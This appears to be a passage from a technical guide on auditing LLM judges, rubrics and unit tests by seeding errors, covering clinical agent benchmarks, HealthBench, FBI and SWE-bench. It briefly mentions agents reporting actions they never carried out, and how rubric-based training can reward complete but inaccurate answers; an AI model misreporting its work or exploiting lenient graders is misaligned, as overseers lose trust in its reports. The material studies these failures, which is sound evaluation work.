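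The judge could not reliably detect errors from the final answer alone, even when the error changed that answer. A wrong blood test result can look as plausible as the right one, and the judge had nothing to compare it with. Showing the judge the server's responses as well raised discrimination for misreported values by 0.64. Adding the agent's reasoning then lowered it by 0.18, possibly because the reasoning sometimes repeated the false value.

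Ghafouri also compared the benchmark's grader, the rule-based checker and a majority vote of the six judges, which saw the full record. The last three columns show the percentage of faulty copies that each detected:

| Error | Copies | Benchmark's grader | Rule-based checker | Majority of judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong patient | 60 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Dose ten times too high or low | 18 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
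| Wrong unit | 60 | 100 | 30 | 100 |
| Test result ignored | 60 | 100 | 100 | 85 |
| Required laboratory check skipped | 38 | 0 | 100 | 95 |
| Value misreported | 60 | 100 | 70 | 35 |
| Action reported but not carried out | 60 | 100 | 100 | 90 |
| Wrong code for a test, drug or referral | 60 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| All | 416 | 91 | 71 | 87 |

The benchmark's grader detected 91 per cent of the errors overall but none of the 38 skipped laboratory checks. It compares answers with a reference and applies rules to the orders, so it accepts a correct order from an agent that never looked at the test result. The judges' majority caught only 35 per cent of the misreported values. Combining the judges' majority with the rule-based checker raised detection to 97 per cent.

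That 97 per cent needs careful interpretation, because the rule-based checker and the benchmark's grader both helped to select the correct runs. Neither could raise a false alarm on those runs, so their false-alarm rates in this test are necessarily zero. The judges' false-alarm rate may also be too low, since the selection could have removed borderline runs that would have caused more false alarms. The checker also has rules for patient identity, doses and required laboratory checks, so its perfect detection of errors in those areas is unsurprising.

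The results for individual judges show why sensitivity can be a poor way to choose between them:

| Judge, with the full record | Sensitivity | False-alarm rate | Paired discrimination | Paired AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss 120B | 96% | 14% | 0.77 | 0.93 |
| Qwen3 32B | 89% | 5% | 0.81 | 0.93 |
| Qwen3 8B | 87% | 13% | 0.67 | 0.86 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85% | 3% | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| MedGemma 27B | 78% | 3% | 0.73 | 0.89 |
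| gpt-oss 20B | 71% | 1% | 0.69 | 0.81 |

The judge gpt-oss 120B had the highest sensitivity but also the most false alarms, and it came third on paired discrimination. A correct run with several faulty copies counts once in the false-alarm rate but once per copy in paired discrimination, so paired discrimination isn't exactly the difference between the first two columns. Ghafouri does not give a formula for paired AUROC, so those figures may not follow the definition above exactly.

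MedGemma, a version of Gemma 3 with extra medical training, missed four of the nine tenfold overdoses, while the other judges caught all nine. An evaluator who cares about patient safety should report these errors separately, because they make up only 2 per cent of the faulty copies and barely affect the total.

### Repeated grading

Ghafouri had the judges regrade a 10 per cent sample, and the verdicts agreed in 93.4 per cent of cases. Agreement can be much lower when the decision is close. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had two older OpenAI models compare 29 pairs of similarly good answers 50 times each. On average, 13.6 per cent of the verdicts went against the majority. The share was no more than 4 to 6 per cent for about half the questions, but above 20 per cent for eight of the 29. A majority vote needed 11 gradings, on average, to have a 95 per cent chance of matching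 the verdict of all 50.

Noise also adds up across a rubric's items when failing one item fails the whole answer. *Into the Unknown* (2026) raises this concern about its own grading of scientific research. Suppose a judge grades the same answer twice on a 20-item rubric. If it has a 99 per cent chance of repeating its verdict on each item, and changes of verdict are independent across items, it will repeat all 20 verdicts only 82 per cent of the time.

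An evaluator should grade mutants and base outputs the same number of times and combine the gradings in the same way as when the suite is in use. If a judge has a 40 per cent chance of flagging a mutant on each grading, a majority of three gradings would flag it 35 per cent of the time, and a majority of 11 only 25 per cent. Voting makes the verdict more stable but, here, wrong more often. To measure the judge itself, the evaluator can instead use the average flag rate over all the gradings.

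Repeated grading cannot correct a mistake that the judge makes every time. Mohammadi tried a majority vote of three gradings, which tripled the cost without a measurable improvement. The vote missed 42 of the 50 invented promises, and in 32 of those cases none of the three gradings had flagged the run. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found a similar problem in essay marking, where each judge made consistent errors but the direction of the error varied between judges. Averaging more marks made the estimated score more precise but did not correct the error.

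### Uncertainty and sample size

Five mutants of one answer are not independent tests, because a confusing question may lead the judge to flag all five and the base output too. *VerifierBench* (2026), which tests checking programs written by language models, found similar clustering. Programs that rejected every output for their task, good or bad, produced 88 to 96 per cent of each model's false rejections.

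Resampling by task allows for this. The evaluator draws tasks at random, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original set. Each drawn task includes all its base outputs and mutants, and a task drawn twice counts twice. The evaluator recalculates the score and repeats the process thousands of times. The middle 95 per cent of the results form the confidence interval. Ghafouri resampled 162 tasks 10,000 times. Resampling single mutants would usually make the interval too narrow. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples whole questions for the same reason. It cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluations of language models report standard errors 40 to 60 per cent too small.

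A simple formula gives an idea of the cost of reusing base outputs. With m mutants per base output and a correlation of r between their results, the design effect is

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × r

If 40 base outputs have five mutants each and r is 0.3, the design effect is 2.2. The 200 mutants then provide about as much information as 91 independent ones, so collecting more base outputs is usually better than writing more mutants of each.

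For independent pairs, the standard error of paired discrimination is

standard error = √[(d − D²) ÷ n]

where n is the number of pairs, D is the paired discrimination and d is the share of pairs in which the judge flags only one version. In the example of 100 pairs, d is 0.40 and D is 0.30, so the standard error is about 0.056 and the 95 per cent interval runs from 0.19 to 0.41. The judge is clearly doing better than chance, but the test cannot distinguish a poor judge from a mediocre one.

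Comparing two judges on the same mutants requires a similar calculation. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives the standard formula for comparing two models on the same questions, which also works for two judges:

mutants needed ≈ 7.85 × (d − g²) ÷ g²

Here g is the difference in sensitivity that the evaluator wants to detect, and d is the share of mutants on which the judges' verdicts differ. The constant 7.85 gives an 80 per cent chance of finding a difference of that size at the usual 5 per cent significance level. If the judges disagree on 20 per cent of mutants, it takes about 150 independent mutants to detect a 10-point difference and 620 to detect a 5-point one. If the mutants share base outputs, the numbers required are these multiplied by the design effect. Kotawala shows that grouping can change conclusions on the MMLU-Pro leaderboard. When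 every question counted as independent, the benchmark was too small to separate four of nine neighbouring pairs of models. Grouping the questions by subject raised that number to six.

Small sets can still reveal large effects. Shah and colleagues had only 24 pairs for some comparisons, so at least six verdicts had to change, all in the same direction, for a result to be significant at the 5 per cent level. Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 22 of its 23 detections when it received the incomplete list, far more than that minimum. Results for Claude Opus 4.5 were less stable. It lost 1 of 11 detections in a pilot study but 8 of 17 in the main one, mostly because the researchers had removed different entries from the list.

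The same caution applies to each type of error. MedGemma missed four of nine overdoses, which is consistent with a true miss rate anywhere from 19 to 73 per cent. Mohammadi's best judge raised no false alarms on 100 correct runs, but its true rate could still be as high as 3.6 per cent.

### What a flag means when errors are rare

A rate of 3.6 per cent may seem negligible, but it matters a great deal if most outputs are good. Suppose a judge with a sensitivity of 80 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent grades 10,000 answers, 2 per cent of which contain an error:

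| | Answers | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| With an error | 200 | 160 |
| Without an error | 9,800 | 490 |
| Total | 10,000 | 650 |

Only 160 of the 650 flags are right, or about one in four. In a test with equal numbers of mutants and base outputs, 94 per cent of the same judge's flags would be right. The general formula is

precision = s × p ÷ [s × p + f × (1 − p)]

where s is sensitivity, f is the false-alarm rate and p is the prevalence, the share of outputs that contain an error. Raising sensitivity to 100 per cent would increase precision only from 25 to 29 per cent, but cutting the false-alarm rate to 1 per cent would increase it to 62 per cent. In Ghafouri's study, 25 per cent of the strongest judge's warnings would be right if 1 per cent of runs were faulty, and 63 per cent if 5 per cent were.

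For Mohammadi's best judge, the share of flags that are correct depends heavily on the false-alarm rate, which is uncertain. If 5 per cent of runs contain errors, all flags would be correct at a false-alarm rate of zero, but only 55 per cent would be at a rate of 3.6 per cent. Anyone who plans to act on individual flags therefore needs to test the judge on many more good outputs than someone who only wants to compare judges.

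False alarms also distort a suite's overall score. In the table, the judge flags 6.5 per cent of the answers although only 2 per cent are wrong. If the judge's sensitivity and false-alarm rate are known, the evaluator can estimate the true error rate:

true error rate = (share flagged − f) ÷ (s − f)

This gives (0.065 − 0.05) ÷ 0.75, or 2 per cent. The divisor, s − f, equals paired discrimination when each base output has one mutant. It is also the fraction of a real difference in error rates between models that appears in the rates at which their answers are flagged. The judge in the example of 100 pairs has a discrimination of 0.30. If one model makes errors in 10 per cent of its answers and another in 20 per cent, that judge will flag 53 per cent of the first model's answers and 56 per cent of the second's, so a 10-point difference shrinks to 3 points. This assumes that the judge raises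 false alarms equally often for both models and detects their real errors as often as seeded ones.

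## Finding what a rubric or checklist misses

Paired discrimination shows how often a grader catches seeded errors, but not why it misses the others. When the grader uses a rubric, there are three likely reasons: no criterion covers the error, the judge misapplies a criterion that does, or the judge deducts too few marks to change the result. Each needs a different fix, and an evaluator can tell them apart by recording the mark on every criterion as well as the total.

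### How to run the audit

The audit starts with errors from someone who has not seen the criteria, for the reasons given earlier. Farrow and colleagues used this method and contrast it with an earlier medical study in which Yinzhu Chen and colleagues told a model to contradict the rubric.

The judge then marks the base output and the mutant on each criterion. It is best to send a separate request for each criterion, because if the judge marks the whole list at once, a flaw it finds under one criterion may affect its marks on the others. The evaluator keeps every mark and comment, and puts the marks in a table with a row for each error and a column for each criterion.

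The table might look like this for four of the mutants of the electric-car answer. The rubric has four items worth 100 points in total, and the suite passes any answer that scores at least 80.

| Seeded error | Says that the car must stop (40) | Calculations are correct (20) | Says how much to charge (30) | Is clear (10) | Total | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 20 | 30 | 10 | 100 | |
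| "6 kWh to spare" | 0 | 10 | 30 | 10 | 50 | Detected |
| Range of 287 km | 40 | 10 | 30 | 10 | 90 | Penalty too small |
| Charge only 6 kWh | 40 | 20 | 30 | 10 | 100 | Criterion misapplied |
| Frost warning deleted | 40 | 20 | 30 | 10 | 100 | Criterion missing |

The judge detected the wrong range and took off half of the 20 points for calculation, but the answer still passes with 90. A better judge would not change this result much, because calculation is worth so few points. To make the answer fail, the evaluator would have to give calculation more weight or raise the pass mark.

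The last two rows contain identical marks, so the judge's output doesn't show whether a criterion was misapplied or missing. Someone who knows what the error is has to read the criteria and decide whether a careful marker who noticed it would deduct anything. Such a marker would deduct for the charging stop because 6 kWh is the result of a wrong calculation, though not under the item on how much to charge, which any amount satisfies. The deleted frost warning would lose no marks, because none of the four items mentions the weather.

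Very broad criteria complicate this diagnosis. An item such as "the answer is accurate and complete" would cover every error in the table, so every unpenalized error would count as the judge's mistake. That would be true but would do little to help improve the rubric. It is better to count broad items separately and check whether any specific item covers the error.

When the judge has misapplied a criterion, its comments show whether it overlooked the error or found it and failed to act on it.

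The evaluator should also check that the base output scored high enough for an added error to lower its mark. If it already scored zero for its calculations, a new arithmetic error cannot reduce that mark, so the unchanged mark doesn't show whether the judge noticed the error. Farrow and colleagues dropped 64 questions from one benchmark because the original answers scored so low that an added error could not reduce their scores.

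A judge may miss an error because the rubric lacks a criterion for it, because the judge fails to recognize it, or both. To find out which, the evaluator can add the missing criterion, here "warns that frost increases consumption", and grade the pair again. If the judge now deducts marks, the missing criterion was the only problem. If it doesn't, the judge would have missed the error even with a complete rubric.

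The five-row table is only an illustration. A real audit needs many answers for each error type, partly because judges are inconsistent. With that many answers, the columns also become useful for checking individual items. If an item's mark falls for unrelated errors, the drop probably reflects noise or the judge's general loss of confidence in the answer. An item whose mark never falls may cover something that no seeded error touched, or the judge may award the mark automatically.

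### Thirteen clinical errors in three benchmarks

In September 2026, Farrow and colleagues published the most thorough audit of this kind so far, which tested the rubrics of three medical benchmarks. OpenAI's HealthBench has 5,000 health conversations, for which 262 physicians wrote criteria worth −10 to 10 points each. HealthBench Professional has 525 tasks that physicians wrote for clinical users, and LiveMedBench draws on real cases that patients posted online. The audit used 500 questions from HealthBench, almost all of HealthBench Professional and 521 questions from LiveMedBench.

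OpenAI's o3 wrote the original answers, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite put one error into each copy. There were 13 types of error, all of which other studies had documented in medical answers by language models. The maximum size of the edit depended on the type of error. A dosage error could replace up to six tokens (words or parts of words), while fabricated evidence could add up to two sentences. Each benchmark's usual grader then marked both versions, one criterion at a time.

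As described earlier, a second model checked every error and clinicians reviewed a sample. Nine of the 13 error types involve giving a wrong fact or instruction or leaving out a necessary one, and the clinicians thought these errors could change the patient's diagnosis or management in 87 per cent of their reviews. For the other four types, such as overconfidence and needless urgency, the figure was 65 per cent. Some cases were borderline even by the researchers' own standards. Their list of error types illustrates a threshold error with a blood pressure target of 135/85 instead of 130/80, but their instructions to the checking model use the same change, in a patient with a more urgent problem, as an example of an edit too minor to accept.

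| Benchmark | Pairs | Original scored higher | Tie | Altered answer scored higher | Paired AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 1,921 | 31.1% | 57.7% | 11.2% | 0.599 |
| LiveMedBench | 2,700 | 16.1% | 76.6% | 7.3% | 0.544 |
| HealthBench Professional | 1,723 | 7.0% | 89.2% | 3.7% | 0.516 |

Ties were the most common result on all three benchmarks. HealthBench Professional had the most, probably because its rubrics average about two criteria per question, compared with 11 for HealthBench. When the researchers had GPT-4.1 regrade the same HealthBench answers on another day, 13 per cent of the pairs changed from one result (win, tie or loss) to another. Inconsistent grading could therefore explain many of the cases where the altered answer scored higher.

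Some of the ties may be correct, because Farrow and colleagues did not verify that the original answers were error-free, and a passage may already have been wrong before it was altered. A mistake elsewhere in an answer should matter less, since it appears in both versions.

Results differ widely between types of error, which the totals don't show. The last column of this table covers only HealthBench and gives the share of altered answers for which the rubric had no question-specific criterion relevant to the error.

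| Error type | What the altered answer does | Original scored higher | Tie | Paired AUROC | No relevant criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under-triage | Advises waiting when the patient needs care | 73% | 24% | 0.846 | 24% |
| Treatment error | Recommends treatment that the evidence contradicts | 61% | 34% | 0.774 | 45% |
| Missed contraindication | Recommends something unsafe for this patient | 57% | 39% | 0.761 | 47% |
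| Over-triage | Urges immediate care for a minor problem | 47% | 42% | 0.675 | 47% |
| Omission | Leaves out a critical step or safeguard | 34% | 56% | 0.615 | 35% |
| Wrong diagnosis | Misdiagnoses the patient | 31% | 56% | 0.593 | 41% |
| Overgeneralisation | Applies a finding to too many people | 20% | 70% | 0.552 | 64% |
| Dosage error | Gives the wrong dose or schedule | 20% | 69% | 0.541 | 72% |
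| Overconfidence | Claims unwarranted certainty | 18% | 73% | 0.541 | 79% |
| Additional diagnosis | Adds an unsupported diagnosis | 19% | 67% | 0.524 | 80% |
| Threshold error | Gives the wrong cut-off or target | 16% | 72% | 0.518 | 88% |
| Evidence fabrication | Cites an invented study or guideline | 19% | 66% | 0.516 | 95% |

The thirteenth type, failure to seek information, had only six pairs on HealthBench, too few to interpret.

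Dosage and threshold errors were among the worst detected, and neither type had an AUROC clearly above the 0.5 expected by chance. Disagreement about what counts as an error cannot explain this, because the clinicians had confirmed every dosage and threshold error they reviewed. The error types also ranked in broadly similar orders on the three benchmarks, so the weakness is unlikely to come from how one group of physicians wrote its rubrics.

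The AUROC also depended somewhat on which model wrote the base outputs. In a separate comparison, it was 0.608 for errors in o3's answers and 0.664 for errors in answers by OpenBioLLM-70B, a much weaker medical model. The weaker model's answers were less than half as long, which explains part of the gap. An evaluator who audits a rubric with short answers from an old model may therefore overestimate how well it works on answers from current models.

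### Missing criteria and weak ones

To explain the ties, Farrow and colleagues had three models compare the HealthBench criteria with the errors. By majority vote, 66 per cent of the altered answers had no question-specific criterion about the error. The differences between error types are consistent with the earlier point that a rubric writer can foresee the need for urgent care but not every number in an answer.

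In nearly all the ties, the grader had given both answers the same verdict on every criterion. A tie can also occur when changes in the marks on two or more criteria cancel out, but this happened in only 1.2 per cent of cases.

Missing criteria do not explain everything, however. The researchers also calculated a paired AUROC for individual criteria:

| Type of criterion | Paired AUROC |
|---|---|
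| Written for the question and relevant to the error | 0.609 |
| Shared by many questions | 0.541 |
| Written for the question but irrelevant to the error | 0.508 |

Relevant criteria did better than general ones, and irrelevant ones were little better than chance, as they should be. But the relevant criteria's score of 0.609 is still low. It corresponds to a paired discrimination of about 0.22, which means most relevant criteria did not detect the error. There are three possible explanations. The original answer may already have failed the criterion. The criterion may have been too loose, since one that only mentioned the drug counted as relevant to a dosage error even if it didn't specify the dose. Or the grader may have misapplied it. The published figures do not separate these explanations, so it is plausible but not fully established that coverage is the main limit. Adding a relevant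 criterion to every rubric would help only if those criteria worked better than the existing ones.

A stronger grader solves part of the problem. On a similar set of 2,039 HealthBench pairs, the paired AUROC rose from 0.608 with GPT-4.1 to 0.656 with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Detection improved from 0.512 to 0.780 for unsupported extra diagnoses and from 0.591 to 0.722 for wrong diagnoses, but barely changed for threshold errors (0.549 to 0.539). A grader with more medical knowledge can recognise a bad diagnosis under a general criterion, but it apparently doesn't check each number unless a criterion requires it.

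More criteria alone were not enough. On HealthBench, questions with longer rubrics had fewer ties, but the extra criteria broke ties sometimes in favour of the original and sometimes against it. Among untied pairs, the original scored higher 88 per cent of the time when the rubric had about two to six criteria, but only 68 per cent of the time when it had 16 to 31. The AUROC was similar for both groups.

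What matters more is whether the criteria contain facts to check. Farrow and colleagues tested this on MedHallu, a set of medical questions that each come with a correct answer and a false one. They compared three kinds of rubric on 490 pairs:

| Rubric | Example of a criterion, or how the criteria read | AUROC with Qwen3-14B | AUROC with GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed list of 12 items | "Medically accurate" | 0.583 | 0.794 |
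| OpenRubrics, about 8 items per question | General principles chosen for the question | 0.626 | 0.669 |
| RubricHub, about 29 items per question | Specific facts that the answer should state | 0.785 | 0.826 |

How well the fixed list works depends heavily on what the grader already knows. On the hardest false answers, Qwen3-14B had an AUROC of 0.397 with that list, so it tended to give the false answer the higher score. With specific facts, the small model did almost as well as the larger one. In the middle row, criteria chosen for the question did worse with GPT-4.1 than the fixed list of 12 items, which is a reason not to judge rubrics by appearance.

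The researchers then removed the fact-checking criteria from the RubricHub rubrics for the 195 hardest questions. With GPT-4.1 as the grader, the AUROC fell from 0.792 to 0.662 and the share of ties rose from 4 to 39 per cent. Fact-checking criteria made up 79 per cent of the total, and removing that many criteria of any kind would produce more ties. But among criteria that at least one of the two answers met, fact-checking criteria were about twice as likely as the others to be met only by the correct answer.

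These conditions are unusually favourable for a rubric. RubricHub had access to most of the abstract of the research paper that the correct answer came from, so it could list the relevant facts. A small model that only checked whether the abstract supported each answer did almost as well. Someone writing a rubric for an open question about a patient has no such abstract to work from.

### What targeted criteria and web searches recovered

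If the rubric lacks a criterion for wrong doses, the obvious remedy is to add one. Farrow and colleagues turned each of their 13 error types into a criterion, such as one that deducts 7 points if the answer gives a wrong dose. GPT-4.1 applied them to the original and altered HealthBench answers. These are the results for six of the types:

| Error type | Altered answers flagged for the right error | Matching originals flagged for that error |
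|---|---|---|
| Evidence fabrication | 90.6% | 1.1% |
| Over-triage | 86.4% | 0% |
| Treatment error | 61.8% | 0% |
| Dosage error | 30.8% | 1.4% |
| Threshold error | 16.7% | 1.8% |
| Omission | 2.2% | 0% |

The grader knew exactly what kind of error to look for, which it would not know in practice. Even so, it missed more than two-thirds of the dosage errors and five-sixths of the threshold errors. The lack of a criterion was evidently not the only obstacle to catching these errors. A criterion that forbids wrong doses does not state the correct dose, so the grader has to know it already.

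GPT-4.1's apparently excellent result on fabricated evidence came mostly from reacting to the presence of a cited study. In a control test, the researchers replaced the invented study in 30 altered answers with a real one published after 2024. GPT-4.1 still called the evidence fabricated in 29 of them, sometimes on the grounds that 2026 was in the future. It did the same in eight of ten other answers that used real studies from before 2024. The false-alarm rate of 1.1 per cent on the original answers was misleading, presumably because few of them cited studies in the same way. An evaluator who adds a criterion for one kind of error needs control edits that resemble that error.

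Another criterion, for failing to seek information, was useless simply because it flagged about 45 per cent of the 500 original answers.

The researchers also tried giving the grader outside evidence. The automated fact-checker mentioned earlier was a simplified version of SAFE, a Google DeepMind method that splits an answer into separate claims, searches the web for each one and decides whether the results support it. They ran it on 380 pairs that the HealthBench rubrics had scored as ties. These covered every type of error except the two kinds of omission, because a search cannot check a claim that has been removed.

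The method picked out the error as a claim to check in 88.7 per cent of the altered answers, and it found 87.5 per cent of those claims unsupported. It therefore flagged about 78 per cent of errors that the rubrics had missed completely. It did particularly well on fabricated evidence, where it flagged all 35 errors, and on wrong doses.

But it also flagged 55.3 per cent of the original answers, and nobody checked how many of those were wrong, so the false-alarm rate is unknown. Farrow and colleagues' main text says the figure refers to claims from the original answers in general, whereas the caption to their detailed results says it refers to the original version of the altered claim. If the caption is right, the two rates are directly comparable and differ by only about 22 percentage points. If the figure covers any claim in the original, it is less worrying, because answers contained about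 32 claims on average and one doubtful claim would be enough to get an answer flagged. The experiment shows that a search can find errors that a rubric misses, but not that its flags are reliable enough to justify lowering a score.

### The 2024 test that came first

The approach goes back to June 2024, when Doddapaneni and colleagues released a test set called FBI, the first large attempt to map the blind spots of LLM judges this way. Farrow and colleagues cite it among their predecessors. Its judges, including GPT-4-Turbo, are long out of date, so the miss rates are now of historical interest, but the comparison between grading methods is still useful.

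The set contains 1,884 answers with errors of 22 types and 516 answers with harmless changes. The error types fall into four groups:

- Long-form writing: grammar, spelling, consistency, chronology, coherence and comprehensiveness.
- Facts: a related but wrong fact, a wrong name, an added falsehood, a wrong number, a reversed fact and a removed fact.
- Following instructions: doing too much, doing too little, ignoring the format, breaking the required sequence and making unfounded assumptions.
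- Reasoning: wrong calculations, miscopied numbers, a wrong final answer, wrong units and a wrong formula.

The next table shows how GPT-4-Turbo did with three sets of instructions. The first four columns of figures give the percentage of errors it missed, and the last gives the percentage of harmless changes that affected its score.

| What the judge had | Writing | Facts | Instructions | Reasoning | Harmless changes |
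|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question and answer only | 57 | 54 | 57 | 25 | 29 |
| A rubric as well | 85 | 73 | 80 | 33 | 4 |
| A correct answer for reference | 26 | 11 | 49 | 4 | 37 |

The judge appeared to do worse with the rubric, and Doddapaneni and colleagues suggest that extra criteria may make grading more thorough without helping the judge to find subtle errors. But many of the apparent detections without a rubric were probably noise, because the score also changed for 29 per cent of harmless edits (last column). Subtracting the rate for harmless edits from the detection rate for factual errors gives 17 points without the rubric and 23 with it. After the same correction, the judge also does better with the rubric on instructions and reasoning, and slightly worse on writing. The correction is rough, because the harmless edits came from a mixture of tasks, but it removes most of the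 case against the rubric.

The rubric also used a scale of only 1 to 3, which left no room for a small deduction. Widening the scale to 1 to 5 helped slightly. Some of these misses in the audit may have been errors whose penalties were too small to show on the original scale.

The results varied by error type, much as the medical ones did. With the rubric, the judge missed all 71 chronology errors, all 49 broken sequences and 68 of 69 removed facts. It missed only 47 of 149 wrong calculations and 19 of 83 miscopied numbers, which it could find by working through the answer.

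Giving the judge a correct answer for reference helped more than anything else, though the comparison is not exact. In that test, an error counted as missed only if the altered answer got a perfect score, so a harsh judge could do well without finding any errors. By this measure, Llama 3 70B missed at most 5 per cent of errors in any group, but it also gave a perfect score to only 13 per cent of the answers with harmless changes.

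### Seven errors in a data science project

A small test from November 2026 shows how hard it is to work out from total marks why an error was missed. Alexander took a finished statistical study of earthquakes, including its code and written report, and made seven copies with one error each. Seven current models graded the original and every copy three times. The rubric, adapted from an undergraduate course, has 26 items worth a total of 108 points, which are converted to a percentage.

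The table gives the average mark over all seven graders and the rubric item or rule that comes closest to covering each error.

| Planted error | Average mark | Closest item or rule |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95 | |
| Random numbers presented as downloaded data | 14 | Rule: zero overall for generated data |
| Adjustment for latitude missing from the model but described in the report | 90 | Model (10 points) |
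| Wrong main finding in the headline | 92 | Results (10 points) |
| Tests that check nothing | 92 | Tests (4 points) |
| Wrong organisation named as the source of the data | 93 | Data (10 points) |
| Claim to estimate a causal effect when the model estimates an association | 93 | Estimand, the quantity to estimate (1 point) |
| Reference to a table that does not resolve | 95 | Cross-references (1 point) |

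Only the fabricated data changed the mark substantially, because of a special rule. Six of the seven graders applied the rule and gave zero. The seventh, Claude Haiku 4.5, gave all eight versions 100 per cent, including the one with fabricated data.

The graders did not necessarily overlook the other six errors. The item on tests is worth 4 of the 108 points, or 3.7 per cent of the mark, and it covers tests of both simulated and real data. An average fall of 3 points is about as much as the rubric allows, so most graders may have noticed that the tests checked nothing. The item for cross-references allows a deduction of less than 1 per cent for a broken one, because the person who wrote the rubric decided in advance that this error should hardly matter.

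The causal claim looks more like a gap in the criteria. In Alexander's summary of the rubric, the relevant item requires a separate paragraph stating what the report is estimating, so a report meets the requirement even if that paragraph states the wrong thing.

The missing adjustment comes closest to a failure by the graders, because the item on the model is worth 10 points and they had both the code and the report. Their marks fell by an average of 5 points, but the graders differed a great deal. GPT-6 Sol lowered its mark from 92 to 77, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash gave 98 both times.

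A single grader's score normally varies by almost 4 points, so a change of 2 or 3 points is hard to distinguish from that variation. The marks and comments on each item would settle most of these questions. The test also used only one project, so it is weak evidence of how often such errors go undetected.

### Whether a rubric should catch every error

A reasonable defence of rubrics is that they are designed to measure whether an answer meets stated requirements, not to certify that it contains no errors. On this view, a rubric hasn't failed if its score stays the same when someone seeds errors outside its criteria, because it was never meant to detect them.

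The defence works well for the data science rubric, which is meant to assess whether students can carry out and present a complete project. A mark of 95 per cent means that the project has the required parts. Alexander acknowledges that the score measures how well a submission meets 26 explicit items and that the study does not examine whether the analysis is right. On that reading, giving cross-references a low weight is a choice about priorities. Farrow and colleagues also accept part of the argument, writing that a rubric score shows that an answer meets the criteria but not that it is free of clinically important errors.

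When a judge misapplies a criterion in the rubric, the score is wrong as a measure of the stated requirements. For example, the rubric may have an item for correct arithmetic, but the judge gives full marks to a wrong sum. The same applies to general items such as "medically accurate". Including such an item makes the absence of errors a requirement, even if the judge cannot enforce it.

HealthBench is meant to measure the safety of models as well as their performance, and some of its criteria give negative points for harmful or undesirable content. Yet most wrong doses left its scores unchanged, so on this evidence the scores would be of little use to a hospital that wanted to know which of two models gives more wrong doses. The criteria did not cover doses, which explains why the scores did not change but does not make them any more suitable for the hospital's decision or for supporting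 a broader claim.

The defence is weakest when developers train models on rubric scores. Such training doesn't discourage errors that the rubric doesn't penalize, and a longer answer that covers more required points may score higher even if some of its details are false. Farrow and colleagues cite work by Mahmoud and colleagues in which this kind of training made answers more complete but less accurate. If a rubric misses many errors when it is written, training on it may make those errors more common.

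## Testing the unit tests behind coding benchmarks

Many coding benchmarks use unit tests instead of an LLM judge to grade answers. These tests check only what their writers thought of, so they too can pass an answer that is slightly wrong.

The best-studied example is SWE-bench, released in 2023. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how it works. Each task starts from an issue, a bug report or request that the developers of a Python project have already dealt with. An AI agent receives the issue and the code from before the fix, then writes a patch, or change to the code. The benchmark runs two sets of tests that the agent hasn't seen. The first set fails on the old code and should pass if the patch resolves the issue. The second set passes on the old code and should still pass if the patch has broken nothing else. A patch must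 pass every test to count as correct. In 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of these tasks and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified, which became a standard measure of coding ability.

In each task, the developers who fixed the issue wrote the new tests to confirm that their own fix, the reference patch, worked. They had no reason to consider the mistakes that other patches might contain.

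### How a wrong patch passes

Sometimes no test runs the affected code. *Probe to Generate* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a task from the web framework Django in which the function `escape` had to format text differently. A second function, `urlize`, reads that text and reverses the formatting, so the reference patch changes both. One agent changed only `escape` and passed because the tests never run `urlize`.

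In other cases the tests run the code but don't check the behaviour that is wrong. In another Django task, the fixed code should split a list into pages and return `Page` objects instead of plain lists. The test converts the result to a list before checking its contents, so it also accepts patches that return plain lists.

Li and colleagues examined 77 tasks whose tests had accepted a wrong patch. In 43, the tests used too few inputs. In 15 they skipped part of the changed code, in 13 they checked the result too loosely, and in 6 they did not account for something in the program's environment, such as a password already stored on the computer.

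### One function and three tests

Suppose a shop's website uses the function `page_count` to work out how many pages it needs to list its products. The old code is `return items // size`, where `//` divides and drops the remainder. A user reports that `page_count(25, 10)` returns 2, so the last five products never appear, and asks for a `ValueError` when the page size is 0. This is the reference patch:

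```
def page_count(items, size):
    if size == 0:
        raise ValueError("size is 0")
    return (items + size - 1) // size
```

A wrong patch has the same first three lines but ends with `return items // size + 1`. It returns the right page count for 25 products, but for 20 products it returns 3 instead of 2, which leaves an empty page at the end. A valid alternative uses the reference formula and words the error as "page size cannot be 0".

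| Test | Reference patch | Wrong patch | Valid alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| `page_count(25, 10)` returns 3 | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| `page_count(20, 10)` returns 2 | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| The error for size 0 reads exactly "size is 0" | Pass | Pass | Fail |

The first test runs the faulty line but misses the error, because the two formulas differ only when the products exactly fill the last page. The second test checks that boundary, but it also passes on the old code, so a developer who only wants to show that the bug is fixed has no reason to write it. The third test accepts the wrong patch. It also rejects a correct one, because it requires particular wording that the user never asked for.

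### How SWE-ABS strengthens the tests

Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, automated the search for missing tests. Their system, released in March 2026, uses GPT-5 to write both the tests and the wrong patches:

1. GPT-5 reads the issue, the reference patch and the developers' tests, then writes more tests with a wider range of inputs.
2. It looks for new tests that depend on details of the reference patch, such as the exact wording of an error, and loosens them. The reference patch must still pass.
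3. A program finds the relevant code by slicing. It starts from the lines that the reference patch changed, then follows their variables back to the lines that set them and forward to the lines that use them. It stays within the same function or class.
4. The system measures which of these lines the tests run, and GPT-5 adds tests for the others.
5. GPT-5 writes up to two mutants of the reference patch. Each should contain a subtle error related to the issue but still pass the developers' tests. Three models vote on whether the mutant is relevant and whether it really behaves differently from the reference.
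6. The system runs the strengthened tests on the mutants. If a wrong mutant passes, GPT-5 writes a test that rejects it. If an equivalent mutant fails, GPT-5 loosens the test responsible.

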